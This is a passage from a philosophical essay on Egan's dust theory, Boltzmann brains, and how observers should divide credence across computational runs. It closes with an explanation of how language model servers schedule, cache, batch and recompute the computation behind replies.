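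For example, suppose an observer looks at a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, and the laws of its world predict one particular pattern. If those laws are real, the observer will almost certainly see that pattern. But if the dust contains each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns equally often alongside the same observer, the chance of seeing the predicted one is about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰. A hundred squares is a tiny part of what we can see, so the chance that everything in view would fit the laws is far smaller.

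The usual reply is that no one could exist in chaos to notice it. Moravec makes a version of this point about physical constants such as the speed of light. He argues that our biochemistry wouldn't work if they varied, so we always find ourselves in a world where these constants suit us and have stayed steady long enough for us to evolve.

Egan answers that an observer with an enduring sense of its own existence needs much less order than we find. He doesn't explain why, but the reason follows from the theory. We need steady laws because our brains need oxygen and our later thoughts depend on our earlier ones, whereas an observer in the dust needs only a later state, anywhere, that contains the right memories. If the sky turned to static and the furniture dissolved, some state in the dust would contain the memory of seeing it happen. The reply about biochemistry therefore relies on a kind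 of causal dependence that *Causes* discarded.

Another reply, which seems mistaken, is that only people in an orderly world would doubt the dust theory, so it is no surprise that we, who doubt it, live in one. We can fairly take our existence for granted, since we couldn't have observed otherwise. But we could have observed a chaotic world and believed the dust theory. If we may also take our doubts for granted, we can explain away any evidence against any theory in the same way.

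However, if the dust contains infinitely many orderly arrangements and infinitely many chaotic ones, the objection's "billions of times more" has no meaning until we decide how to weight them. Moravec suggests that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universes that can contain us, much as we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456. A rule that gave more weight to arrangements with shorter descriptions might favor our world. But such a rule would be an addition to the dust theory, since Egan claims only that the arrangements exist.

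Egan wrote the ending of *Permutation City* partly out of this dissatisfaction. Two simulated worlds compete to be the primary reality, which couldn't happen if every arrangement with observers persisted. He meant to suggest some deeper principle, but says he never managed to make the idea precise.

### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists have a similar problem. In a universe that has settled into disorder, particles will occasionally fall into order by chance, given enough time. A fluctuation that reduces entropy (roughly, disorder) by an amount Δ*S* has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−Δ*S*/*k*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. Forming one brain with false memories of a long life takes a far smaller reduction than forming a whole galaxy. If the universe lasts long enough, these "Boltzmann brains" could greatly outnumber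 brains that evolved.

A Boltzmann brain differs from Egan's dust because its parts are in one place and act on one another, so it can have a thought in the ordinary way for as long as it lasts. It also exists at a definite external time, even if it can't know what that time is. Whether such brains exist depends on physics, since some cosmological theories predict them and others don't. Someone can reject *Causes* and still worry about being a Boltzmann brain.

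Treating a series of these brains as one mind brings back the dust theory. Suppose one brain forms, thinks for a second and dissolves, and a trillion years later another forms with exactly the memories the first would have had. This case is like that of Sam and Fred, but without the demon. Each second contains a real thought, but by Lewis's test the two seconds don't belong to one life.

Both ideas also cast doubt on their own evidence. If I were a Boltzmann brain, my memories of physics lessons would be accidents, and I would have no reason to trust the physics that led me to suspect it. Zuboff's story ends with the same problem. A second thinker, also named Spoilar, notices that the heads of the people working at the baths already contain all the firings that any experience needs. His own experiences might then exist only as scattered firings like these, and if so, he has no grounds for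 believing in neurons, or in the discoveries that started the project. So nobody could come to know the dust theory by reasoning from facts about real brains, as Zuboff's scientists did, though this doesn't prove the theory false.

### Order without a clock

Suppose, despite all this, that the dust theory is true. Where in time would the counting subject be when it says "six"?

Neither external time nor causes could put the states in order, so any order would have to come from their content. The state for "six" includes a memory of saying "five", but the state for "five" includes no memory of saying "six". We could therefore say that state A comes before state B if B records everything A records and something more. This rule puts the ten counts in the usual order wherever they occur.

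The physicist Julian Barbour has proposed something like this for the whole universe. In his physics, there is only a collection of complete configurations of the universe, which he calls Nows, and time does not flow. Some Nows contain fossils, layers of rock and memories that fit together as if they were records of a single past. He calls such Nows time capsules, and thinks they are why we believe in time.

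Records can't always determine the order of states. If the subject forgets something, a later state may record less than an earlier one. Many states between "five" and "six" will also hold the same memories, so the rule can't rank them. The order can branch too. If the subject sees a flash of light after "five" in one state and hears a bell after "five" in another, both states come after "five" but neither comes before the other. The amount of time between states is even harder to determine. The subject's simulated clock may show 12:00:06, but if the dust contains a matching state in which the clock shows noon tomorrow, nothing outside the two states makes one of the clocks right.

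We could get a finer order from the subject's program by placing one state directly after another whenever the program's rule would turn the first into the second. But this order would depend only on the rule and the descriptions of the states, so a different rule would give a different order, and the order would hold even if the states never occurred.

Memory would change too. Ordinarily, I remember an event only if it happened and helped to produce my memory. Otherwise, I only seem to remember it. In the pure dust theory, every past that a state seems to remember exists somewhere, but no past produces any memory, so the difference between Sam's memories of his childhood and Fred's would disappear.

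The question "what time is it outside?" would be the hardest to answer. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) discusses Alice, whose conscious state occurs at two separate times. It argues that she couldn't experience them as different times, because a difference in experience would make the conscious states different. If the state for "six" occurs in a laboratory in 1990 and in a gas cloud a million years later, the subject can't tell which occurrence it is in. So far this is only ignorance, because we could assign each occurrence its own center, and each center would have its own correct answer.

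But the dust theory doesn't give us a definite list of occurrences. By *Encoding*, the same event counts as "six" under one rule, as "nine" under another, and as part of someone else's life under a third. Lewis allows us to extend a time traveler's personal time to the events around him, so that someone about to leave for ancient Rome can say that Caesar, who died long ago, will die soon. He warns against extending it so far that it no longer helps us track the traveler's life. In the dust, some rule would make Caesar's death simultaneous with any given stage of any possible life.

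Barbour's physics avoids this difficulty. Each of his Nows is a configuration of the whole universe, so a Now that contains the subject saying "six" also contains the clocks outside its machine, and we can read the time from them. A state in the dust has no surroundings except those it represents, so we can read the time only from the clock on the simulated wall.

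## How much credence should each possible center get?

Suppose the steady machine and the slow machine each run the count once, in the same world, and the subject knows this. When the subject says "six", it is in the same state on both machines, so it can't tell which one it is on. It has two possible centers and must divide its credence between them.

The natural answer is half each, which follows from a principle Elga (2004) calls Indifference in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Two centered worlds are "similar" if they share a possible world and the subjects at their centers are in states they couldn't tell apart. Indifference requires equal credence in similar centered worlds. It doesn't require you to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because the vat belongs to a different possible world.

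In one of Elga's examples, O'Leary spends the night in the trunk of a car. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. Whenever he wakes, he should have a credence of 1/2 that it is one o'clock and 1/2 that it is two. In another example, Dr. Evil learns that a philosophical defense force has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate is reading the same message in a replica of Dr. Evil's base and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be only 50% confident that he is the original.

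### Why exactly half?

Elga's argument concerns a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Al and the duplicate then wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads:

1. It should be 10%.
2. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

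The second claim implies that being Al after tails is nine times as likely as being Al after heads. The third implies that being the duplicate after tails is also nine times as likely as being Al after heads, so the two positions after tails are equally likely. Together with the first claim, this gives 45% to each position after tails and 5% to each position after heads.

The third claim is controversial. Elga defends it with a variant in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes, and Elga thinks he has learned nothing relevant to how the coin landed.

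But someone who rejects Indifference might think Al should be 90% confident that he is Al, whatever the coin does. For this person, "heads and Al" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and so does "tails and the duplicate", so learning that one of the two is true should raise Al's credence in heads to 50%. The third claim holds only for someone who already divides the credence evenly, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't.

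Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea of a coin's odds (uncertainty) is different from knowing that they are even (risk). One could therefore refuse to give the subject's two centers any precise credence. But if the subject needs precise numbers, equal ones are hard to avoid, because it has no reason to favor either machine.

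Indifference is harder to apply when the centers aren't easy to count. Elga defines a center in the usual way, as an individual paired with a time. The subject spends about one second of external time on "six" on the steady machine and about a thousand seconds on the slow one. Each period contains infinitely many instants, so counting instants doesn't help. If we count external seconds, the slow machine has about a thousand times as many centers.

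### Observer-moments

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of a 2002 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a unit for such cases, the observer-moment, which is a brief segment of an observer's existence. He holds that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class, meaning the ones you should compare it with.

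His example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and can't remember anything for long. Posters in both rooms explain the setup. Twice as many of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so he should always be 2/3 confident that he is there.

Bostrom supports such answers with bets. Suppose that every five minutes someone sells Mr. Amnesiac a ticket that pays a dollar if he is in Room 1. He buys 24 tickets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2. At a price of *x* dollars, his total gain is 24(1 − *x*) − 12*x*, which is zero when *x* is 2/3.

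Bostrom doesn't specify how long an observer-moment lasts, and argues that he doesn't need to. Room 1 has twice as many whether each segment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as they are all equally long. But this leaves open which kind of time we should use to measure their length. The choice makes no difference in Mr. Amnesiac's case, because his experience runs at the same rate as the clock.

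Bostrom suggests using subjective time, by which he means the actual amount of cognition and experience, not the observer's impression of it. If two computers ran similar minds, the one with the faster clock rate would then produce more observer-moments per second. He adds that the rest of his discussion doesn't depend on this. In a footnote he wonders whether individual thoughts might be a more fundamental unit, and whether clearer or more intense observer-moments should get extra weight.

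### Runs, seconds and steps

The table applies four possible units to three cases. The first is the choice between the slow run and the steady one. The second is the choice between a run with a standard time step and one with a step a tenth as long, on equally fast machines. The third is the share of the paused run that goes to the saved state.

| Unit that gets equal weight | Slow run rather than steady | Finer run rather than standard | Saved state in the paused run |
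|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1/2 | 1/2 | Undefined, since there is only one run |
| Model second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Step | 1/2 | 10/11 | 0 |
| External second | 10,000/10,010, or about 0.999 | 10/11 | 3,600/3,610, or about 0.997 |

Weighting by external seconds makes the subject almost certain that it is on the slow machine, although it has the same ten seconds' worth of thoughts on both. In the paused run, it also gives nearly all the weight to the pause, when the mind is a file on a disk and the machine computes nothing.

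Including the file in the reference class would distort the subject's other beliefs, even though a subject that says "six" can tell that it isn't a file. Take the case of the fair coin that decides whether there is an hour's pause after "five". If the reference class contains every external second of the run, paused or not, the second in which the subject says "six" is one of 10 without the pause and one of 3,610 with it. By Bostrom's principle, the subject is then 361 times more likely to find itself at "six" if there is no pause, so its credence that there was no pause would have to be 361/362, or about 99.7%, instead of 1/2.

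Bostrom avoids results like this by putting observer-moments that differ in relevant information into different reference classes. In one of his examples, an incubator tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the incubator creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard; if it lands tails, it creates only the black-bearded one. Each person spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. If every hour of every life belongs to one reference class, someone who discovers that he has a black beard should give heads a credence of only 1/3, because hours spent in the light with a black beard make up a quarter of the total after heads and half of it after tails. Separating the observer-moments by relevant information leaves the credence at 1/2.

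If we restrict the subject's reference class to stages that say "six", the subject's credence in heads also stays at 1/2. The file then gets no weight, however long it stays on the disk.

If time steps counted equally, the subject would have to be about 91% confident that its programmer had chosen the finer step, even though a finer step hardly changes its thoughts. Bostrom's suggestion about subjective time doesn't have this result.

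Weighting by run gives the right answer when each run contains the subject's present state exactly once. It doesn't cover every case, since Mr. Amnesiac has only one life and still needs to divide his credence between two rooms. Always giving the two machines equal weight would also be wrong. Suppose the steady machine keeps restarting the count from its initial state during the 10,000 seconds that the slow machine takes to finish once. The steady machine completes 1,000 counts, so it runs 1,000 of the 1,001 stages at which the subject says "six", and the subject should be 1,000/1,001 confident that it is on that machine. Speed matters here only because the faster machine has time for more counts.

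For a single kind of mind, it seems best to give equal credence to equal amounts of subjective time, which model time measures well as long as the program is the same. If a computer simulates Mr. Amnesiac and runs a thousand times slower while he is in Room 2, he spends two hours of external time in Room 1 and a thousand in Room 2. Weighting by external time would make him 99.8% confident of being in Room 2. But if he bets every five minutes by the simulated clock on his wall, he still buys 24 tickets in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2, so the fair price is still 2/3 of a dollar.

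A bookmaker could instead visit every five minutes by an outside clock. Most of her visits would then come while Mr. Amnesiac was partway through a single thought in Room 2. She could record a bet for him each time, but he couldn't make a separate decision for each one.

### The inspector's odds

Weights based on external seconds can be right for an outside observer. Suppose the steady run and the slow run happen one after the other, taking 10,010 seconds in all, and an inspector looks in at a random moment. She should be 99.9% confident of finding the slow run. If she inspects the paused run at a random moment, she should be 99.7% confident of finding a saved file.

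These numbers come from how she chooses her moment. If a hospital admits equal numbers of patients for one day and for a hundred days, a visitor who picks an occupied bed at random will nearly always find a long-stay patient, because those patients occupy beds for more days. But a newly admitted patient who hasn't heard how long she will stay should think the two lengths equally likely, because each patient has only one first day.

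(A patient who forgets how many days she has been there is in a different position. She has a hundred days of experience in a long stay and one in a short stay, so she should favor the long stay. A slow run doesn't contain extra experience in this way.)

The subject can come to share the inspector's odds if she sends it a signal, such as a flash of light in the simulated room at the moment she picks. The flash has a 99.9% chance of occurring on the slow run, so a subject that sees it should be 99.9% confident that it is on the slow run. If the subject reaches "ten" without seeing a flash, it should be 99.9% confident that it is on the steady run. Before it knows whether there will be a flash, its credence in each run should be 1/2. The two later credences average to this because, overall, the subject is as likely to see a flash as not.

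### Can there be half an experience?

Giving the two runs equal weight assumes that each has an experience of its own. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is that two brains in exactly the same state share one experience. He found only one explicit opinion in the literature, Zuboff's, which favored Unification.

Bostrom argues that Unification would have unacceptable consequences for ethics. If it were true, copying a brain in severe pain wouldn't add any pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so nothing we did could create pain or pleasure. In a 2008 mailing-list reply, Bruno Marchal called this "not an argument, but wishful thinking". He thinks ethics can survive even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rarer than others.

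Bostrom's argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin and others will mistakenly measure it at 3.1. If the true value is 2.7, far more observers will get 2.7, which is why our reading is evidence for that value. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so the mistaken readings would be as common as the correct ones.

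Unification would also make a brain's experience depend on events far away. Your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it entered a sequence of states that another brain had gone through millions of years ago. Similarly, the slow run would add no experience to what the steady run had already produced.

If we accept Duplication, we have to explain when one run becomes two. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise. He first draws an imaginary plane along each wire, then replaces it with a thin layer of insulation, and finally moves the halves apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing. Adding the insulation makes the halves work independently, because current can no longer flow around a blockage in one half through the other, so the second experience must begin at that step.

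He then breaks this stage into smaller ones. If he insulates only one component, such as a logic gate, the duplicated part is much too simple to have an experience. If he insulates a large enough part of the circuit for long enough, the corresponding part of the experience occurs twice. For instance, if someone split the counting subject's whole computer before "six" and rejoined the halves after "eight", there would be two stages for each count from six to eight and one for each of the others.

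The case is stranger if the components are unreliable. Bostrom considers logic gates that give the correct output with a probability of 0.99. A computation that used such a gate 1,000 times would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of running without error. Would an error-free run on such a machine produce the experience?

Bostrom's answer depends on why the gates are unreliable. In one case, each gate has a dependable mechanism that a chance device can disable. If no device disables its gate during a run, the machine has carried out the computation. If some do and the outputs are correct by luck, the machine has only imitated it. The case is harder when a gate's basic tendency is itself probabilistic. We can imagine a series of machines that runs from perfectly reliable gates to gates whose outputs are random. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience stops suddenly somewhere in the series,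 so he suggests that its quantity falls smoothly. On this view, a machine might produce 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly like a whole one.

If credence follows the quantity of experience, a subject that knows it is either on a reliable machine or on one that produces 0.85 times as much of the same experience should give the reliable machine 1/1.85, or about 54%. This step is doubtful because the subject is already having the thought when it asks which machine it is on. It isn't clear why the fact that a machine's components might have failed should make the subject less likely to be on that machine. Bostrom mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable machine carries out the computation at all, in which case there may be no definite number of centers to divide credence among.

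### Weight by length of description

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested giving more weight to centers that shorter computer programs can pick out, instead of starting by counting equal units. The programmer Hal Finney set out this weighting in a 2005 mailing-list post, *UD + ASSA*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later developed it.

In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, the weight of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal computer would output it when given a random program. This is roughly 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Finney suspects that the shortest programs for observers like us have one part that creates a universe and another that selects the observer. Two centers in the same universe share the first part, so their relative weight depends only on the length of the second, which acts as the center's address.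 A center whose address is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

This rule gives a scattered mind very little weight. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify a place and time in the universe, and a thought consists of 500 states. If the states arise one after another on a single machine, the program needs one address and a short instruction to follow the machine. If they arise at 500 unrelated places and times, it needs 500 addresses, or 50,000 bits, so the scattered thought gets less weight by a factor of about 2^49,900. Someone could therefore believe that scattered minds exist, as the dust theory implies, and still be almost certain that they are not one. The rule also gives less weight to contrived interpretations like those of Putnam's rock, because the program has to include the interpretation.

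A pause takes far fewer bits to specify, since the program can follow the machine until it resumes. The same is true of any irregularity that has a short rule, such as taking turns every second. For Durham's scrambled states, a truly random order of 10,000 states takes about 118,000 bits to specify, but a pseudo-random order may take only a few hundred, because a short program can generate it. The two would look equally disordered to an observer. If each state contains a simulated clock, a program could collect the states from the machine and sort them by clock reading, so neither order would add many bits.

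A center's weight can also depend on objects that play no part in its computation. In *Re: Is the universe computable*, Finney (2004) considers a stack containing information that would help a program find a simulation. He concludes that on Dai's approach the stack increases the simulation's weight, and that knocking it over would remove the increase. By the same reasoning, a scattered subject's weight would rise if someone kept a list of all its locations somewhere easy to find, and would fall again if the list were destroyed. It is hard to see why the subject's credence should depend on the list.

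The proposal also conflicts with Indifference. Suppose a million machines run the same count and a program finds each machine by its number. The number 1 takes one binary digit and 874,203 takes twenty, so under the proposal the subject should think it is about half a million times more likely to be on machine 1 than on machine 874,203. A different way of finding the machines would favor different ones. But unequal weights have an advantage if there are infinitely many copies, because credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one, while infinitely many equal credences can't.

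The proposal also doesn't settle whether to count runs, steps or seconds. If the program locates "six" by external time, it needs about ten fewer bits to specify a stretch of a thousand seconds than a stretch of one, so the slow run gets about a thousand times the weight. If the program locates "six" as a numbered state of the machine, the two runs get about the same weight. A thicker wire might gain weight in the same way as a slower run, because it contains more locations for a program to specify. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, a thick wire counts as one until someone insulates its halves from each other.

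We would need to know the shortest program to tell which answer is correct, and Finney concedes that no computer can calculate the weights exactly. The shortest program also depends on the choice of universal computer. Finney points out that changing the computer changes the weights by at most a constant factor. This factor matters little for very long descriptions, but it can be enormous, and a difference of ten bits is enough to decide between the steady and slow runs.

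Another objection is that the rule excludes some possibilities altogether. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai imagines aliens who sell black boxes that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. However well a box performed in tests, someone who used this weighting would have to deny that it was genuine. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, accepts that this is a challenge, because the rule gives such devices a probability of zero and we aren't absolutely certain that they can't exist. The physicist Markus Müller's related theory also starts from an observer's probabilities and derives an external world from them. Mueller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, says that the theory predicts its own limitations.

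Dai himself gave up the proposal. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagines that a scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 copies of you. You must then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he supports your family. All the copies give the same answer.

Multiplying the probability of each outcome by the number of copies gives 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 for 0 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the other numbers, so the proposal makes you 91% confident in 0. Yet you should guess that the result wasn't 0, because that answer helps your family nine times out of ten. Dai concludes that we can choose well by considering the outcomes we care about, without asking how likely we are to be in each position.

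Finney replied that if the copies had lived separate lives for a few days, the idea that you were probably one of the 91 would be compelling, but you should still ignore it when you guessed. Dai agreed, and asked why we should bother with a probability that we end up ignoring. One answer is that the case was about helping someone else. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, pointed out that the problem would change if you wanted a reward for yourself. If every copy that guessed correctly got its own reward, guessing 0 would produce an average of 9.1 rewards, while guessing against 0 would produce only 0.9.

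## How is a language model's reply computed in time?

The schedules discussed so far come from thought experiments, but companies already run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on almost equally irregular schedules to save money. Philosophers dispute whether such a program could have a mind, but it computes its replies the same way whether or not it could.

### Tokens, passes and layers

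A server first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs a forward pass, a fixed series of calculations that takes in tokens and produces a probability for each possible next token. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another pass. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

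Each pass goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every position in the text has a long list of numbers, which each layer replaces with a new list. A layer calculates a position's new list using only the old lists for that position and all earlier ones. From each old list, the layer derives a key and a value. The key determines how much later positions draw on that position, and the value is what they draw from it.

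The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a pass as

(*y*, Δ*C*) = *F*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* stands for the new tokens, *C* for the existing cache, *y* for the next token and Δ*C* for the keys and values that the pass adds. The first pass takes in the whole prompt and starts with an empty cache. Each later pass takes in only the token that the server has just drawn. A token therefore has no keys and values when the server draws it, and gets them only in the next pass. The last token of a reply has none until the conversation continues.

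Between two passes, the state of the computation is little more than the list of tokens so far. A server can continue the reply from that list, given the model and the sampling settings. The cache saves a lot of work, but it isn't essential because the server can rebuild it from the tokens.

### Which orders do the layers allow?

Suppose a text has just two tokens, A and B, and the model has just two layers. Write A1 for the work on A in the first layer, A2 for the work on A in the second, and so on. A2 needs A1, and B2 needs both A1 and B1. Of the 24 ways to order the four steps, the machine can use five:

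1. A1, B1, A2, B2
2. A1, B1, B2, A2
3. A1, A2, B1, B2
4. B1, A1, A2, B2
5. B1, A1, B2, A2

If A and B both belong to the prompt, all five orders are possible, and in two of them the server finishes B before A. In practice, it computes A1 and B1 together, then A2 and B2 together. If A is the last token of the prompt and B is the first token of the reply, B is not determined until the server finishes A2, so only the third order is possible.

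When a model with 60 layers processes a prompt, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is 60 steps long, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Later tokens draw on earlier ones, but the machine can process them all at once. A reply of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, one after another, so its chain has 60,000 steps.

### Many conversations in one pass

The server spends most of each pass loading the model's weights from memory. These are the billions of numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every user, so the server can load them once and use them for many conversations. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, generating a token for one user takes nearly as long as generating one for each of 256 users.

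Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, processed many conversations together in August 2025. It joined the tokens of all the current conversations into one long sequence and used a mask to stop each token from drawing on any conversation but its own. One pass through the model could include part of one person's prompt and the fortieth token of someone else's reply.

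Early systems kept a group of conversations together until the longest reply was finished. Under continuous batching, which *GAUSS* (2026) traces to a system called Orca, a finished conversation can leave after any pass and a waiting one can take its place. Servers also split long prompts into chunks and spread them over several passes, because processing a long prompt in one pass would delay the next token in the other conversations.

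The time a token takes therefore depends partly on how busy the server is with other people's requests. On the interleaved schedule, the machine alternated between two subjects, but the server processes many conversations in the same multiplication. We can still tell them apart by their caches, because each token's calculation uses only the keys and values of its own conversation.

Other people's conversations can also slightly affect the result. Computers round their numbers, so regrouping a sum can change its total, unlike in Durham's equation (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3). If a machine rounds to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. How a processor groups additions can depend on how many tokens are in the pass. The effect is tiny, but if two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, it can occasionally change which one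 the server picks. The schedule therefore sometimes affects a real language model's states, although by stipulation it had no effect in the counting example.

### Dropping the cache

The cache grows with every token, and the machine can run out of memory for it. vLLM manages this memory in blocks of 16 tokens, using a 2023 method called PagedAttention. When too few blocks are free, vLLM may preempt a conversation, which means it stops working on that conversation and gives its blocks to other conversations.

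To resume the conversation later, the server can either copy the cache to slower memory and bring it back, much as the operator saved and reloaded the counting subject, or discard the cache and recompute it from the tokens. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, recomputation is the default because it has less overhead in the program's current design.

Recomputing is usually much faster than the original computation. A reply of 100 tokens takes 100 passes the first time, because each pass needs the token produced by the one before. Once all the tokens exist, the server can process them together, like a prompt. In the example with A and B, B is now available from the start, so all five orders are possible again. The machine will normally do B1 before or alongside A2, although B1 had to wait for A2 the first time.

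### A conversation over two days

Suppose a user sends the four-token prompt "Please count for me" at noon on Monday and gets the reply "one two three". Each word is one token, each pass takes 20 milliseconds, and the server ends the reply after three tokens. (A real chatbot would also add tokens to mark the beginning and end of each message.) After "two", the server preempts the conversation for 300 milliseconds and drops its cache. The user comes back at noon on Wednesday and writes "Keep going".

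| Time after noon | Tokens that the pass takes in | Token it produces | Tokens in the cache afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 0–20 ms | "Please count for me" | "one" | 4 |
| Monday, 20–40 ms | "one" | "two" | 5 |
| Monday, 40–340 ms | No pass, because of the preemption | None | 0 |
| Monday, 340–360 ms | "Please count for me one two" | "three" | 6 |
| Until Wednesday noon | No pass; the server discards the cache | None | 0 |
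| Wednesday, 0–20 ms | "Please count for me one two three Keep going" | "four" | 9 |

The user sees "one" after 20 milliseconds, "two" after 40 and "three" after 360, but the text itself doesn't show the delay. If the server had copied the cache to slower memory instead of dropping it, the third pass would have processed only "two", and "three" would have arrived at about the same time, ignoring the time to move the cache.

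The four passes take 80 milliseconds in total, spread over two days. Together they process 20 tokens, counting repeats, although only nine tokens come before "four" in the conversation. The machine processes each word of the original prompt three times, "one" three times and "two" twice. It doesn't process "three" until Wednesday, even though the user read it on Monday. With no preemption and a cache that lasted until Wednesday, the passes would have processed four, one, one and three tokens, with no repeats.

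Commercial services don't promise to keep a cache for two days. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a lifetime of five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price. Each use of the cache renews the lifetime, which runs from the start of a request. If a reply takes four minutes, the user has about one minute after it ends to send the next message. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its newer models and may keep a cache for longer. Even then, a new request can use the cache only if it reaches a machine that holds it. (A conversation this short would be below OpenAI's minimum of 1,024 tokens for caching anyway.)

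Wednesday's pass is partly a replay and partly a new computation. The words "one", "two" and "three" come from the stored text, so if someone had changed "one" to "nine" on Tuesday, "two" would still have come after it. But the machine recalculates all the keys and values, so the change would have affected those of every later token, and perhaps the choice of "four". Later results within the layers therefore depend on earlier ones in the normal way, while the order of words in the old reply depends on what the machine did on Monday.

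### Shared beginnings

Many conversations begin with the same text. Suppose a company puts a 2,000-token manual in front of every customer's question. The server can process the manual once and reuse its keys and values for every customer, which is called prefix caching. If two customers are waiting at the same time, vLLM keeps one copy of the keys and values and records that two conversations are using it, much as two copies of the counting subject could share part of a run before they split. *Tutti* (2026) reports that reusing a cached prompt can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%.

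The beginnings have to match exactly. Above the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the first word of the manual would make the stored results for the rest of it useless, while changing the last sentence would affect only the results from there on. vLLM checks for matches by giving each full block of 16 tokens a label calculated from its own tokens and the previous block's label. Apart from rare coincidences, two blocks share a label only if their tokens and all the tokens before them are the same.

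When conversations share a manual, some of the computation behind a reply may be older than the conversation. If one customer writes at 9:00 and another at 9:10, the second reply uses keys and values that the machine calculated at 9:00. OpenAI also lets developers prepare a cache in advance with a request that produces no reply, so even the reply to the first customer of the day can use earlier computation.

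### Drafts that the server throws away

Another method, speculative decoding, lets the server produce several reply tokens in one pass of the large model. It goes back to 2023 papers by Leviathan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. A small, fast model first drafts the next few tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in one pass, as if it were part of a prompt, and calculates its own probabilities at each position. The server goes through the draft from left to right, keeps tokens until it rejects one, and discards the rest.

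The server decides which drafted tokens to keep by a rule that prevents the small model from biasing the reply. Let *p* be the large model's probability for a drafted token and *q* the small model's. If *p* is at least *q*, the server keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does, in proportion to the difference.

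For example, suppose the next token is either "two" or "2". The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.5 each. The small model drafts "two" 80% of the time, and the server keeps it with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so "two" appears with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The small model drafts "2" the other 20% of the time, and the server always keeps it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the server rejects "two" and replaces it with "2", so "2" appears with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Both probabilities are the same as they would be without the draft.

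Suppose that in Monday's conversation the small model has drafted "two four" by the time the large model finishes its first pass. The second pass then takes in "one two four". The server keeps "two", rejects "four" and draws "three" in its place. The reply is complete after 40 milliseconds, before the preemption would have begun. But the large model has also processed "four" in every layer, as the continuation of a count that skips three, and calculated what might come after it. The server discards these results without showing them to the user.

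Discarding drafted tokens is normal. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says that a draft of eight tokens can yield three to six tokens per pass. One of these comes directly from the large model, so the server discards about three to six of the eight drafted tokens.

### From one machine to another

A large model may not fit on a single processor, so a server can divide it among several. The server can put the lower layers on one processor and the upper layers on the next, so every token passes through both. It can also split the work within each layer among processors that exchange results as they go.

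A conversation can also move between machines while the model is replying. Processing a prompt and generating a reply put different demands on the hardware, so some services use separate machines for them. In the setup Gordic describes, one machine processes the prompt and saves the cache to shared storage, and a second loads the cache and generates the reply. In Monday's conversation, the second machine would take over after the first pass, with four tokens in the cache.

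If a machine breaks down, its cache may be lost. NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture* describes how the company's Dynamo software keeps a list of the prompt and all the reply tokens so far, and sends it to a working machine, which rebuilds the cache and continues. If Monday's machine had failed after "two", its replacement would have taken in "Please count for me one two" and produced "three", as the original machine did after the preemption. The user receives one continuous reply. According to NVIDIA's *Request Migration*, this feature is off by default.

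A conversation also does not have to resume on the same machine after the user has been away. On Wednesday, any machine that runs the same model could process the nine tokens and continue the count.

### Replies that don't grow from left to right

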